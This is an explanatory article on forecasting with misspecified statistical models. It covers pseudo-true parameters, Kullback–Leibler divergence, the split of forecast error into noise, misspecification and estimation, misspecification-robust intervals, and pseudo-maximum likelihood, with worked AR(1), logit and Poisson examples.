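# Forecasting with a misspecified parametric model: what the estimates converge to, how they are distributed, and what can be inferred about the forecasts

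## Models, estimators and the three sources of forecast error

A statistical forecast usually starts from a model with a few unknown parameters. The forecaster estimates them from past data and uses the fitted model to predict, for example, next quarter's inflation or tomorrow's electricity demand. Such a model rarely describes exactly how the data arise, whatever values its parameters take, although much of the textbook theory assumes that it does for the right values. The econometrician Halbert White wrote in *Approximate Nonlinear Forecasting Methods* that economic models are typically misspecified, and so their forecasts only approximate the best possible forecast. Research on forecasting with misspecified models examines what the estimates mean, how much they vary from sample to sample, and how far anyone can trust the forecasts and the intervals around them.

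### The basic terms

The data-generating process is the real probability mechanism that produced the observations. The textbook chapter *Time Series* (Shalizi, 2016) uses the yearly number of lynxes trapped in the Mackenzie River region of Canada as an example. Only one record exists, but statisticians treat it as one realisation of a partly random process that could have produced other records.

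A parametric model is a family of probability distributions indexed by a fixed, finite number of parameters. The normal distributions are one such family, with a mean and a variance as parameters. For a series over time, a common choice is the first-order autoregression, or AR(1),

$$y_t = \varphi\, y_{t-1} + u_t ,$$

in which each value is a multiple φ of the previous value plus a fresh shock. Each pair of values for φ and the shock variance picks out one member of the family.

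An estimator is a rule that turns data into a guess at the parameters. Least squares, for instance, gives $\hat\varphi = \sum y_t y_{t-1} / \sum y_{t-1}^2$. The plug-in forecast is the result of putting the estimate into the model's forecast formula. If $\hat\varphi$ is 0.3 and the latest observation is 2, the forecast of the next observation is 0.6.

A loss function attaches a cost to a forecast error. Under squared-error loss, a miss of 2 costs 4. The expected loss on new data is the risk, which McDonald, Shalizi and Schervish (2012), in *Nonparametric risk bounds for time-series forecasting*, make the target of their guarantees for misspecified models. Squared error has a convenient property. For any fixed guess $m$ at a random quantity $Y$,

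$$E(Y-m)^2 = \operatorname{Var}(Y) + (E[Y]-m)^2 ,$$

and the guess enters only the second term, which is zero when $m = E[Y]$. The same argument, applied after conditioning on the past, makes the conditional mean the best forecast.

A series is strictly stationary if the joint distribution of any block of consecutive observations doesn't depend on when the block starts. Weak stationarity requires only a constant mean and covariances that depend only on the distance in time between two observations. Repeated rolls of a die meet both definitions, but raw monthly temperatures meet neither because July differs from January. If a series is stationary and its dependence fades fast enough with distance, averages over one long record converge to the expectations of the process, so a single history is enough to learn from. Dependence can still make those averages less precise. Let τ be the sum of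 the absolute autocorrelations from lag one onward. The variance of the sample mean is then at most $(1+2\tau)/n$ times the variance of one observation, so $n$ dependent observations can be equivalent to as few as $n/(1+2\tau)$ independent ones. Shalizi gives the extreme case of a series that repeats its first value forever, where a thousand observations contain no more information than one.

An estimator is consistent if it converges in probability to its target as the sample grows. The share of heads in repeated flips of a fair coin converges to 0.5 in this sense. It is asymptotically normal if its error, magnified by the square root of the sample size, approaches a normal distribution:

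$$\sqrt{n}\,(\hat\theta - \theta_0) \to N(0, V).$$

For the coin, $V = 0.25$, so the standard error is 0.05 after 100 flips and 0.025 after 400. If the family contains the data-generating process, $\theta_0$ is the true parameter. Otherwise there is no true parameter, and under standard conditions the estimator converges to the best-fitting value, called the pseudo-true parameter. Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026) stress in *True and Pseudo-True Parameters* that this value often differs from the quantity of economic interest. The estimator is usually still asymptotically normal, but with a different variance.

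### Misspecification and its common forms

A parametric family is correctly specified when it includes the data-generating process and misspecified otherwise, by the definition in Shalizi's *How to Tell That Your Model Is Wrong; and, What Happens Afterwards*, a review of White's 1994 monograph on the subject. Shalizi concedes that someone may have written down a completely correct parametric model for a real problem, but thinks it would be stupid to assume that this is common. A family can also be right about one feature of the data and wrong about the rest. For example, it may have the correct conditional mean but the wrong distribution around it. That error does not harm point forecasts under squared error, but it can make forecast probabilities wrong, such as the probability of a flood.

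Forecasters run into misspecification in a handful of recurring forms, which often come mixed.

- The distribution can be wrong. *Closed-form estimation of the exponential scale under two-sided informative random censorship* (2026) examines an exponential distribution fitted to lifetimes that follow some other law. When the shape of the true law departs by 10% from the exponential, the best-fitting exponential still puts every cumulative probability within 0.04 of its true value. That is about the size of the random error which a more flexible estimator makes with 750 observations.
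- The functional form can be wrong. In an example from another of his chapters, Shalizi, in *Regression Basics*, fits a straight line to data in which $y$ first rises with $x$ and then falls. The two halves cancel. The fitted slope is −0.046, with a p-value of 0.64, and a reader of the regression output would conclude that $x$ is no help in predicting $y$.
- The model can have too few lags, that is, too short a memory. This happens easily by accident, as González Sopeña, Dasgupta and colleagues, in *How poorly does my forecast perform under a wrong ARIMA model?*, illustrate with an older result on ARMA models, which combine lagged values of the series with lagged shocks. From 50 observations of one such process, a method for choosing the number of lags found the right orders only 34% of the time.
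- The forecaster can omit a variable. A model of electricity demand that uses past demand and ignores the weather forecast is misspecified for the purpose of predicting demand given both.
- The process can change while the model's parameters stay fixed. Hendry (2000), in *A General Forecast-error Taxonomy*, singles out deterministic shifts (a jump in the average level of a series is the simplest kind) as a major cause of systematic forecast failure, and finds that other sources of error seem to pose fewer problems.

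### Splitting the error

Suppose the forecaster has data up to time $n$ and wants $y_{n+1}$. Write $m_n$ for the conditional mean of $y_{n+1}$ given the past, which is the best possible forecast under squared error. Write $f_n(\theta)$ for the model's forecast at parameter value θ, $\theta^*$ for the value that makes the family forecast best, and $\hat\theta$ for the estimate. Adding and subtracting the two intermediate forecasts gives

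$$y_{n+1} - f_n(\hat\theta) = \underbrace{(y_{n+1} - m_n)}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{(m_n - f_n(\theta^*))}_{\text{misspecification}} + \underbrace{(f_n(\theta^*) - f_n(\hat\theta))}_{\text{estimation}} .$$

The first part is noise that can't be predicted from the past of the series. The second is the difference between the best possible forecast and the best forecast from the model family. The third arises because the forecaster uses an estimate instead of $\theta^*$.

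Squaring and taking expectations produces the three mean squares plus cross terms. Those that involve the noise vanish, because the noise has mean zero whatever the past was and the other two parts depend only on the past. One cross term is left,

$$2\,E\big[(m_n - f_n(\theta^*))\,(f_n(\theta^*) - f_n(\hat\theta))\big].$$

If the model is correct, this part is zero because $m_n$ equals $f_n(\theta^*)$. It is generally not zero in a misspecified model, since the same data supply both the estimate and the starting point of the forecast. González Sopeña and colleagues show that both this part and the estimation part go to zero in large samples.

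Machine-learning theory has a version of this decomposition with no cross term. It subtracts risks, whereas the formula above squares differences between forecasts. The approximation error is the risk of the best member of the family minus the lowest possible risk, and the estimation error is the risk of the fitted member minus that of the best member. Their sum is exactly the risk of the fitted member minus the lowest possible risk. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) warns that this split is similar but not identical to the split into bias and variance. Bias measures how far the *average* fitted forecast is from the truth, and that average need not be the best forecast in the family.

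How large are the parts in practice? González Sopeña and colleagues simulated 5,000 series from the process $y_t = 0.8y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t - 0.3\varepsilon_{t-1}$ and forecast one step ahead with the correct model and with two wrong ones: an AR(1), and an MA(1), a first-order moving average that keeps the lagged shock and drops the lagged value. The table gives the increase in mean squared error, as a percentage of the noise variance, with 100 observations per series. (The estimation column includes the cross term.)

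| Fitted model | Added by misspecification | Added by estimation |
|---|---|---|
| ARMA(1,1), correct | 0 | 1.74 |
| AR(1) | 3.06 | 1.07 |
| MA(1) | 25.38 | 1.03 |

With 1,000 observations, the values in the estimation column fall almost to zero, while those in the misspecification column hardly change. Of the three parts, only estimation error shrinks as data accumulate. The two wrong models also differ by a factor of eight, so we can infer little about a model's forecasts from the fact that it is misspecified.

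The misspecification part is fixed for a given model family, but a forecaster can reduce it by enlarging the family. In the same simulations, autoregressions with four or more lags brought it close to zero, though each extra coefficient raised the estimation part. With few data, a misspecified model can therefore forecast better than a correctly specified one. Shalizi generated 20 observations from a constant plus a tiny, rapid sine wave, with enough noise to obscure the wave. The sample mean predicted new data slightly better (a root mean squared error of 0.54) than a fitted curve of the correct sine form (0.55).

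The noise part, too, is unavoidable only for a given set of information. Adding a useful predictor makes some of what looked like noise forecastable. Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object for similar reasons to any fixed division of error into reducible and irreducible parts. The objection is fair, but the algebra still holds for whatever information the forecaster conditions on.

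The stability of the process matters more, because if the process drifts, old observations can mislead and a longer sample is not necessarily better. *Criteria for Classifying Forecasting Methods* (2022) lists drift as one of five sources of forecast uncertainty, along with badly measured inputs and three that correspond to the parts above. *A Treatise on Econometric Forecasting* (Martinez Estrada, 2007) derives an approximation that a forecaster can use to check whether some limited window of data gives the smallest error.

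### The running example

One small example is enough to carry most of the theory. The data follow

$$y_t = e_t + 0.5\,e_{t-1},$$

where the shocks $e_t$ are independent standard normal variables. This is a first-order moving average. The forecaster does not know that, and fits the AR(1) model $y_t = \varphi y_{t-1} + u_t$ with independent normal shocks $u_t$.

The lecture notes *Moving Average Processes* derive the properties of the data for a general coefficient θ and shock variance σ². The variance is $(1+\theta^2)\sigma^2$, which is 1.25 here. Neighbouring values share only the shock $e_{t-1}$, which enters $y_{t-1}$ with weight 1 and $y_t$ with weight 0.5, so their covariance is 0.5 and the first autocorrelation is 0.5/1.25 = 0.4. Values two or more steps apart share no shocks, so every autocorrelation beyond lag one is zero.

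No AR(1) can reproduce this pattern. Its autocorrelation at lag $k$ is $\varphi^k$, so the autocorrelations at positive lags are either all zero or all nonzero, depending on whether $\varphi$ is zero. The model has too few lags, because the forecaster does not observe the shock $e_{t-1}$ and can recover it only from the whole past of the series, while the AR(1) forecast uses only the latest value. The example is otherwise mild, since the data are stationary, their dependence is short, and the forecaster correctly assumes a normal distribution.

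### Two intervals that are easy to confuse

Forecasters put two kinds of interval around a forecast. A confidence interval covers a fixed unknown quantity, such as the conditional mean of the next observation or the probability of an event. A prediction interval covers the future observation itself. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, notes that some well-known authors also call the second kind a confidence interval. He prefers to keep that term for fixed parameters, because a future value is still random at the time of the forecast. *A Projection-Based ARIMA Framework for Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025) makes the same distinction, since the prediction interval has to allow for the next shock and the confidence interval for the conditional mean does not.

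A prediction interval can be much wider than a confidence interval for the mean. With 100 independent draws from a normal distribution with a known standard deviation of 10, a 95% confidence interval for the mean is the sample mean plus or minus 1.96, while a 95% prediction interval for the next draw is the sample mean plus or minus 19.7. With 10,000 draws, the confidence interval narrows to plus or minus 0.196, but the prediction interval narrows only to plus or minus 19.6, because nearly all of its width comes from the noise in the next draw.

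Faymonville, Jentsch and Paparoditis (2025), in *Predictive inference for discrete-valued time series*, put both definitions in symbols. An interval $[l_n, u_n]$ is an asymptotically valid prediction interval at level $1-\beta$ if

$$P(l_n \le X_{n+1} \le u_n \mid X_1,\dots,X_n) \to 1-\beta .$$

The data, and with them the endpoints, are given; the future value is random. For a confidence interval $[L_n, U_n]$ the roles change. Its target might be $p_S$, the probability that the next value falls in a set $S$ given the latest observation, and the requirement is

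$$P(L_n \le p_S \le U_n) \to 1-\delta ,$$

where $p_S$ is a fixed number and the endpoints vary from sample to sample.

When outcomes are discrete, there may be no prediction set with exactly the probability a forecaster wants. Faymonville and colleagues describe an air-quality index with six levels, 0 to 5, whose next value has probabilities 0.58, 0.20, 0.11, 0.09, 0.01 and 0.01. Levels 0 to 2 together have probability 0.89, and adding level 3 gives 0.98. No set of levels has probability exactly 0.95. They propose choosing the set first, estimating its probability, and reporting a confidence interval with that estimate.

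When the model is misspecified, a confidence interval for the conditional mean has an ambiguous target. The target can be the mean under the data-generating process or the mean implied by the best member of the fitted family, and in the running example these differ for almost every history of the series. A prediction interval does not have this ambiguity because its target is the next observation, which does not depend on the fitted model.

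## What the estimator converges to when the model is wrong

As the sample grows, maximum likelihood estimates converge to the member of the misspecified family that is closest to the data-generating process. Which member is closest depends on the measure of distance, and maximum likelihood implies a particular measure.

### From the likelihood to a measure of distance

Take independent observations $X_1,\dots,X_n$ with density $g$, and a model with densities $f(x;\theta)$ that may or may not include $g$. The maximum likelihood estimate $\hat\theta$ is the parameter value with the highest average log-likelihood,

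$$S_n(\theta) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \log f(X_i;\theta).$$

Theorists call $\hat\theta$ a quasi-maximum likelihood estimator when they do not assume that the likelihood is correct. The calculation is the same either way.

At any fixed θ, $S_n(\theta)$ is an average of $n$ independent terms, so by the law of large numbers it converges to its expectation under $g$. The lecture notes Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) derive the central result by adding and subtracting $\log g(X)$ inside that expectation:

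$$E_g[\log f(X;\theta)] = E_g[\log g(X)] - E_g\!\left[\log\frac{g(X)}{f(X;\theta)}\right].$$

The first term on the right does not involve θ. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D(g\,\|\,f_\theta)$, the expected loss of log-likelihood from using $f_\theta$ in place of $g$. Any change in θ that raises the expected log-likelihood lowers the divergence by the same amount. The sample average therefore has a limit whose maximiser is

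$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta D(g\,\|\,f_\theta).$$

The divergence is never negative. Since $-\log$ is a convex function, Jensen's inequality gives

$$D(g\,\|\,f) = E_g\!\left[-\log\frac{f(X)}{g(X)}\right] \ge -\log E_g\!\left[\frac{f(X)}{g(X)}\right] \ge -\log 1 = 0,$$

with equality only when the two densities coincide. The smallest divergence is therefore zero if the family contains $g$. Otherwise it is positive, and $\theta^*$ is the pseudo-true parameter.

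For two normal distributions with the same variance, the divergence is $(\mu_1-\mu_0)^2/(2\sigma^2)$. If the means are one standard deviation apart, the divergence is half a nat per observation, where a nat is the unit of log-likelihood with natural logarithms.

The best approximation within a model can still be poor. For example, an exponential model has density $\lambda e^{-\lambda x}$, and the maximum likelihood estimate of λ is one divided by the sample mean, so $\lambda^* = 1/E[X]$ whatever the real distribution. Suppose lifetimes are uniform between zero and two years. Their mean is one year, so $\lambda^* = 1$. The expected log-likelihood is −1 for the exponential and −ln 2 = −0.693 for the uniform, a divergence of 0.307 nats. The exponential with λ = 1 gives a probability of 13.5% to lifetimes beyond two years, which never occur. With a million observations, the standard error of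 $\hat\lambda$ is about 0.0006, but the estimated probability of these lifetimes is still about 13.5%.

The divergence is also asymmetric. Swapping the two distributions in this example makes it infinite, because the exponential produces lifetimes that are impossible under the uniform. In the direction that matters for maximum likelihood, a model that spreads some probability over impossible outcomes increases the divergence moderately, while one that gives almost no density to outcomes that do occur can increase it without limit.

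### The conditions

Even if $S_n(\theta)$ converges to a limit $S(\theta)$ at each θ, its maximiser may not converge. *Maximum likelihood* (Arellano, 2020) gives a theorem from Newey and McFadden with four conditions under which it does.

- The parameter set is compact, that is, closed and bounded. Otherwise the estimate can run off to infinity. In a logit model, where the log-odds of an event are linear in the predictors, suppose that the event happens whenever $x$ is positive and never when it is negative. Every increase in the slope then raises the likelihood, and no finite slope is best.
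- $S_n$ obeys a uniform law of large numbers, so that the largest gap between $S_n$ and $S$ over the whole parameter set goes to zero. Without this, $S_n$ could have a tall, ever narrower spike at a different place for each sample size. At any fixed θ the spike would eventually be gone, but the maximum would always be on it.
- $S$ is continuous. This rules out a limit that climbs towards its peak height near some other parameter value and drops just before reaching it.
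- $S$ has a unique maximiser. If two predictors are always equal, only the sum of their coefficients affects the fit, and the separate estimates have nothing to settle on. (Forecasts survive this as long as the predictors stay equal, but two best values with different forecasts are a real problem.)

To prove this, we take a small neighbourhood of $\theta^*$. Outside it, compactness, continuity and uniqueness ensure that $S$ is at least some $\delta > 0$ below its peak. By uniform convergence, $S_n$ is eventually within $\delta/2$ of $S$ everywhere. From then on, $S_n$ is higher at $\theta^*$ than at any point outside the neighbourhood, so $\hat\theta$ must lie inside it.

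For a time series, the log-likelihood is the sum of the log densities of each observation given its past. These terms are dependent, but their average still converges if the series is stationary and the dependence between observations fades as they get further apart. The pseudo-true parameter then minimises the average divergence between the real and modelled distributions of the next observation given the past. In the limit, maximum likelihood therefore selects the member of the family whose one-step forecast distributions have the highest expected log-likelihood.

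### How the result came about

Classical proofs that maximum likelihood works, such as Abraham Wald's, assumed that the data-generating process belongs to the model family. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (White, 1982) credits Robert Berk and Peter Huber with apparently being the first to ask, independently, what the estimator converges to when that assumption fails. Berk took a Bayesian approach and mentioned the link to information theory in passing. Huber took a classical approach and in 1967 gave very general conditions under which the estimator converges to a well-defined limit.

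Hirotugu Akaike arrived at the divergence in 1973 through a practical problem, how many factors or lags to put in a model. De Leeuw (2011) retraces the argument in a commentary that shares the title of Akaike's paper, *Information Theory and an Extension of the Maximum Likelihood Principle*. Akaike proposed choosing the estimate with the highest expected log-likelihood for a new observation, independent of the data used for fitting. Computing that expectation requires knowing the data-generating process, but the average log-likelihood approximates it in large samples, so maximum likelihood approximately minimises the divergence. De Leeuw finds Akaike's reasons for choosing the logarithm a little flimsy. He thinks more highly of a property that comes with it, that the divergence for $n$ independent observations is $n$ times the divergence for one.

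White (1982) brought these strands together and also examined whether the estimator is asymptotically normal and whether its properties can reveal that the model is wrong. Domowitz and White (1982), in *Misspecified models with dependent observations*, extended the theory to dependent data, as forecasting requires. Bates and White (1985, online 2010), in *A Unified Theory of Consistent Estimation for Parametric Models*, extended it to dynamic models and to observations whose distributions differ over time. The recent article *On the robustness of mixture models* treats the consistency and asymptotic normality of least squares under misspecification as well established.

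When the model is correct, a consistent estimator is one that converges to the truth. In White's theory, as Shalizi puts it in his review of the 1994 monograph, consistency requires only convergence to the best approximation to the truth, and some forms of misspecification prevent even that. An estimator that is consistent in this weaker sense can still leave the forecaster with a bad model, as the uniform lifetimes show, because the theorem limits the distance between $\hat\theta$ and $\theta^*$ but not the distance between $f_{\theta^*}$ and $g$.

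### The pseudo-true parameter in the running example

The forecaster fits an AR(1) to the moving average $y_t = e_t + 0.5e_{t-1}$. With coefficient φ and shock variance $s^2$, the model's log density of one observation given the previous one is

$$-\tfrac12\log(2\pi s^2) - \frac{(y_t-\varphi y_{t-1})^2}{2s^2}.$$

Only the squared error depends on φ. Since the series has variance 1.25 and neighbouring values have covariance 0.5, its expectation is

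$$E(y_t-\varphi y_{t-1})^2 = 1.25 - 2\varphi(0.5) + 1.25\varphi^2 .$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $2.5\varphi = 1$, so $\varphi^* = 0.4$, which is also the first autocorrelation of the series. The expected squared error at this value is 1.25 − 0.4 + 0.2 = 1.05, so the best $s^2$ is also 1.05. The best forecast from the whole past has an error variance of 1.

Now compare the expected log-likelihoods. With the best choice of variance, a normal forecast whose error variance is $v$ has an expected log-likelihood of $-\tfrac12\log(2\pi v)-\tfrac12$. The divergence is therefore

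$$\tfrac12\ln 1.05 - \tfrac12\ln 1 = 0.024 \text{ nats per observation.}$$

The same calculation works for other values of φ, each with its own best $s^2$.

| φ | Error variance | Divergence (nats per observation) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 0.112 |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 0.048 |
| 0.4 | 1.05 | 0.024 |
| 0.5 | 1.0625 | 0.030 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.112 |

The 0.5 in the data-generating process is the weight on a lagged shock, while φ is the weight on a lagged value, so 0.4 is not an underestimate of 0.5. An AR(1) with φ = 0.5 forecasts slightly worse than one with φ = 0.4, and one with φ = 0.8 is no better than a forecast of zero every time.

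A loss of 0.024 nats is nearly negligible for a single forecast, but over 100 observations the expected loss is 2.4 nats, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 11 in favour of the real process. The loss depends heavily on the moving-average coefficient $a$. In general, $\varphi^* = a/(1+a^2)$, and the best error variance is $(1+a^2+a^4)/(1+a^2)$. The loss is 0.20 nats at $a = 1$ but only 0.00005 nats at $a = 0.1$, where no realistic sample would show that the AR(1) is wrong.

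### The predictors matter too

The best-fitting parameters of a misspecified regression depend on which predictor values are common, whereas the parameters of a correctly specified regression describe only how the response varies with the predictors. Suppose the mean of $y$ given $x$ is exactly $x^2$ and the forecaster fits a straight line by least squares. The best slope is $\operatorname{Cov}(x,x^2)/\operatorname{Var}(x)$, which equals $a+b$ when $x$ is uniform on $[a,b]$.

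| Range of $x$ | Best intercept | Best slope | Forecast at $x=1.5$ (true mean 2.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | −0.17 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 1 to 2 | −2.17 | 3 | 2.33 |

Each line fits well over its own range, with a root mean squared misfit of 0.075. The slope triples even though the relation between $x$ and $y$ is the same in both rows.

*Assumption Lean Regression* (Berk, Buja and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of how this misleads people. In it, income depends on education through the same curve for men and women, but the two groups have different distributions of education. An analyst who fits straight lines will find different slopes and may conclude that education affects income differently for men and women. The slopes differ only because the groups are distributed differently along the curve. The same mechanism can make the results of two trials of an education subsidy appear to conflict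 when their participants started from different average levels of education.

It also undermines the standard practice of treating the predictors as fixed numbers. Textbooks justify this practice on the grounds that the predictors' distribution carries no information about the regression parameters, but Berk and colleagues point out that this is true only when the model is correct. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) proves that the least-squares slopes depend on the predictor distribution if and only if the response is nonlinear. Based on this result, it defines a regression parameter as well specified if its value is the same under every acceptable distribution of the predictors. By this definition, a parameter can be well specified for one response distribution and badly specified for another.

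The practical risk for a forecaster is that future predictors will come from a different range than those used for estimation. The coefficients that were best for the old range are then no longer best, even though the relation between the predictors and the outcome has not changed.

### Is this value worth estimating?

White warned in 1982 that the estimator's limit, the pseudo-true value, may not equal the parameters researchers care about. Andrews and colleagues collect similar remarks from later authors, including Hansen and Lee, who concede that valid inference about pseudo-true values is of limited interest because the values are hard to interpret economically. Most of the literature still computes standard errors for the pseudo-true value. Andrews and colleagues instead ask when a rational decision-maker would act on it.

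They set sampling error aside by supposing that the analyst knows the distribution of the data exactly, as if from an infinite sample. From it the analyst computes $k$ quantities, stacked in a vector $b$. The model implies $b = X\theta$ for a known matrix $X$ and $p$ unknown parameters, with $p$ smaller than $k$. The model is wrong, so in fact

$$b = X\theta + \eta$$

for some unknown error η. Here θ has a true value independent of the model. In their logit example it consists of the log-odds of an event at two predictor values that nobody has observed yet, while $b$ holds the known log-odds at $k$ observed values. The logit model puts all of these on one straight line, and in reality they may lie on a curve.

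The pseudo-true value $\theta_W$ minimises the weighted misfit $(b-X\theta)'W(b-X\theta)$, where $W$ is a matrix of weights. In the logit example, the weights could be the population shares of the observed predictor values. The error $\eta$ has two components. One keeps $b$ off the model's line and determines $J$, the smallest attainable misfit. The other moves $\theta_W$ away from $\theta$ and can't be detected from the data, because another parameter value would fit equally well. So $J$ gives a lower bound on the total error, but the data alone give no upper bound.

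A Bayesian fills this gap with a prior, a probability distribution over θ and η held before seeing the data. Andrews and colleagues consider priors for which the misfit function contains all the information in the data about θ. If the expected error is zero and a few technical conditions hold, a prior has this property exactly when its density for η depends only on the weighted size of η, $\eta'W\eta$. Errors of equal weighted size are then equally plausible, whatever their direction.

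Within this class, posterior beliefs do concentrate on the pseudo-true value if the prior has thin tails and the expected size of the error shrinks to zero, as with a normal prior whose variance vanishes. This happens even when $J$ is large. Someone with such a prior continues to believe that the model is no more wrong than the data require, despite proof that it is badly wrong.

The result breaks down under small changes. Suppose the person gives a probability of one in a million to another fixed prior that allows errors of any size. As the main prior shrinks, a positive $J$ becomes so improbable under it that the alternative ends up with all the weight, and the person's beliefs stay spread out. A main prior with heavier tails, such as a $t$ distribution, has a similar effect even without the mixture. Both failures need $J > 0$, which is normal for a misspecified model with more equations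 than parameters. Andrews and colleagues regard the priors that justify acting on the pseudo-true value alone as implausible in many economic applications.

### Intervals that widen with the misfit

They also propose a remedy. For a combination $v'\theta$ of the parameters, their 95% interval is

$$v'\theta_W \;\pm\; t_{k-p}\,\sqrt{\frac{J}{k-p}}\,\sqrt{v'(X'WX)^{-1}v}\,,$$

where $t_{k-p}$ is the 97.5% point of the $t$ distribution with $k-p$ degrees of freedom. This is the usual regression interval, with the $k$ equations in the role of observations and the model's errors in the role of noise. It requires no limit on how wrong the model may be.

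Numbers make the logit case clearer. Suppose an event has probabilities 0.10, 0.20, 0.40, 0.55 and 0.65 at $x = 1,\dots,5$, all known exactly, and the forecaster wants its probability at $x = 6$. The log-odds are −2.20, −1.39, −0.41, 0.20 and 0.62. With equal weights, the best line has slope 0.72 and reaches 1.53 at $x = 6$, a probability of 0.82. The squared misfits sum to $J = 0.117$, there are three degrees of freedom, and the last square root in the formula is 1.05. The half-width is then

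$$3.18 \times 0.197 \times 1.05 = 0.66,$$

and the interval for the probability runs from 0.71 to 0.90. All of that uncertainty comes from misspecification, as there is no sampling error in the example. If the log-odds missed the same line by twice as much, the interval would run from 0.55 to 0.95.

A more common approach is to assume a limit $d$ on the size of the error and report every parameter value compatible with it. The half-width of the resulting range is proportional to $\sqrt{d^2-J}$, so the range narrows as the observed misfit grows. Andrews and colleagues find this perverse, with good reason. With $d^2 = 0.25$, the range here would be ±0.38 on the log-odds scale, and it would shrink to a single point if $J$ rose to 0.25.

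The prior behind Andrews and colleagues' own interval ignores the direction of the errors, which is a weakness in this example. The five log-odds bend downwards, so anyone who looked at the data would expect the truth to lie below the line. A quadratic curve through them reaches only 0.95 at $x = 6$, a probability of 0.72, which is barely inside the interval. The 95% coverage is also an average over the prior, before seeing the data. For any particular distribution and true value, the interval either contains that value or does not. Andrews and colleagues extend the formula to finite samples by including sampling noise in η, but the coverage is still an average over the prior.

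### When the best approximation is the goal

A forecaster can reply that the argument doesn't apply to forecasting. An economist may want the effect of a tax, which has a true value whether or not the model is right. Someone who predicts the next observation with an AR(1) needs a coefficient that forecasts well, and $\varphi^* = 0.4$ forecasts best by construction. The running example also has no true φ that $\varphi^*$ could differ from.

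Berk and colleagues give two more reasons for accepting a best approximation. Adding variables and transformations until the diagnostics show no problems means reusing the data repeatedly, which invalidates the usual standard errors. The right predictors may also be unavailable. They still want analysts to run diagnostics, but doubt that every deficiency should be repaired.

The reply is sound if the forecaster intends to keep using the fitted family, the estimation criterion matches the loss from forecast errors, and future observations, including the predictors, come from the same process as past ones. Under those conditions the hidden component of the error does no harm, because the forecaster can use past data to estimate the expected loss of future forecasts at every candidate parameter value.

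The reply fails when someone interprets the coefficient as more than a forecasting weight. A reader who takes $\varphi^* = 0.4$ as the persistence of shocks would infer that a shock of size 1 adds 0.4 to the series after one period and 0.16 after two, when the true effects are 0.5 and zero.

It also fails for the logit forecast at $x = 6$. At $x = 3$ the fitted probability is 0.35 and the true probability is 0.40, so the forecaster can see the error and decide whether to tolerate it. The forecast at $x = 6$ is 0.82, and the forecaster has nothing to compare it with until outcomes arrive.

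## When a misspecified model still forecasts the right quantity

A misspecified model with the right form for the conditional mean can still forecast the mean correctly if its estimated parameters converge to the true ones. Whether they do depends on the likelihood.

### Likelihoods that recover the mean

Suppose the conditional mean of $y$ given $x$ is $m(x;\theta_0)$, where $x$ may include past values of the series. The forecaster has the right function $m$, does not know the rest of the distribution, and picks some density $f(y;m)$ with mean $m$. Gourieroux, Monfort and Trognon (1984), in *Pseudo maximum likelihood methods*, proved that the resulting estimator is consistent for $\theta_0$, whatever the true distribution around the mean, if the density belongs to the linear exponential family:

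$$\log f(y;m) = c(m)\,y + b(m) + d(y).$$

Only the first term involves both $y$ and $m$, and it is linear in $y$. Several familiar densities have this form.

| Density | Typical data | $c(m)$ | $c'(m)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, variance 1 | Any real number | $m$ | $1$ |
| Poisson | Counts | $\log m$ | $1/m$ |
| Exponential | Durations | $-1/m$ | $1/m^2$ |
| Bernoulli | Yes or no | $\log\frac{m}{1-m}$ | $\frac{1}{m(1-m)}$ |

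The result follows from the score, the derivative of one observation's log-likelihood. With respect to $m$ it is $c'(m)y + b'(m)$. A density's own score has expectation zero under that density, whose mean is $m$, so $b'(m) = -m\,c'(m)$. By the chain rule, the score for θ is then

$$s(\theta) = c'(m)\,\big(y - m(x;\theta)\big)\,\frac{\partial m(x;\theta)}{\partial\theta}.$$

At $\theta_0$, both $y-m$ and the score have expectation zero given $x$. The argument uses only the mean of the true distribution.

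The parameter $\theta_0$ maximizes the expected log-likelihood, which a zero score alone doesn't establish. If the true mean at some $x$ is $m_0$, the expected log-likelihood there has derivative $c'(m)(m_0-m)$ in $m$, and $c'(m)$ is positive because it equals one over the variance of $f$. The expected log-likelihood therefore rises until $m$ reaches $m_0$ and falls afterwards. Since $\theta_0$ maximizes it at every $x$, it also does so overall, and $\theta_0$ is the pseudo-true parameter as long as no other value gives the same mean function. This holds regardless of which values of $x$ are common, whereas the best straight-line fit to a curve depends on them.

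Other likelihoods lack this property because their scores are not proportional to $y-m$. To see why proportionality is necessary, consider a variable that equals $m+b$ with probability $a/(a+b)$ and $m-a$ otherwise. Its mean is $m$ for all positive $a$ and $b$. If the score $s(y)$ has expectation zero in every such case, then

$$\frac{s(m+b)}{b} = \frac{s(m-a)}{-a},$$

so $s(y)/(y-m)$ is the same for every $y$. Integrating the score over $m$ leads back to the linear exponential family. Gourieroux, Monfort and Renault (2017), in *Consistent Pseudo-Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, obtain the general version of this converse from Farkas's lemma, a result about linear inequalities.

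Fitting a Laplace density, proportional to $e^{-|y-m|}$, estimates the median instead of the mean, because its score is the sign of $y-m$, which averages zero when $m$ is the median. If waiting times are exponential with mean 1, the estimate converges to their median, 0.693. A forecaster who knows that the distribution is symmetric can still use the estimator for the mean, since the mean and median then coincide. *Characterizing M-estimators* (Dimitriadis, Fissler and Ziegel, 2022) extends the converse to features other than the mean. Over a rich enough class of distributions, an estimator that minimises an average loss is consistent for a feature only if the feature's true value minimises the expected loss.

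### Counts with the right mean and the wrong spread

Suppose the number of emergency calls per night has a negative binomial distribution with mean 2 and variance 4. The forecaster fits a Poisson distribution with mean $m$, whose variance is also $m$. The expected log-likelihood is $2\log m - m$ plus a constant, which is highest at $m=2$, so the forecast has the right mean but the wrong probabilities for the number of calls.

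| Calls in a night | True probability | Poisson forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.135 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.271 |
| 2 | 0.188 | 0.271 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.180 |
| 4 | 0.078 | 0.090 |
| 5 | 0.047 | 0.036 |
| 6 or more | 0.0625 | 0.017 |

The Poisson model puts too much probability near the mean and too little at both ends. Under the model, a station that can handle five calls a night will receive more than five on one night in 60. The true rate is one night in 16, and more data will not correct the forecast.

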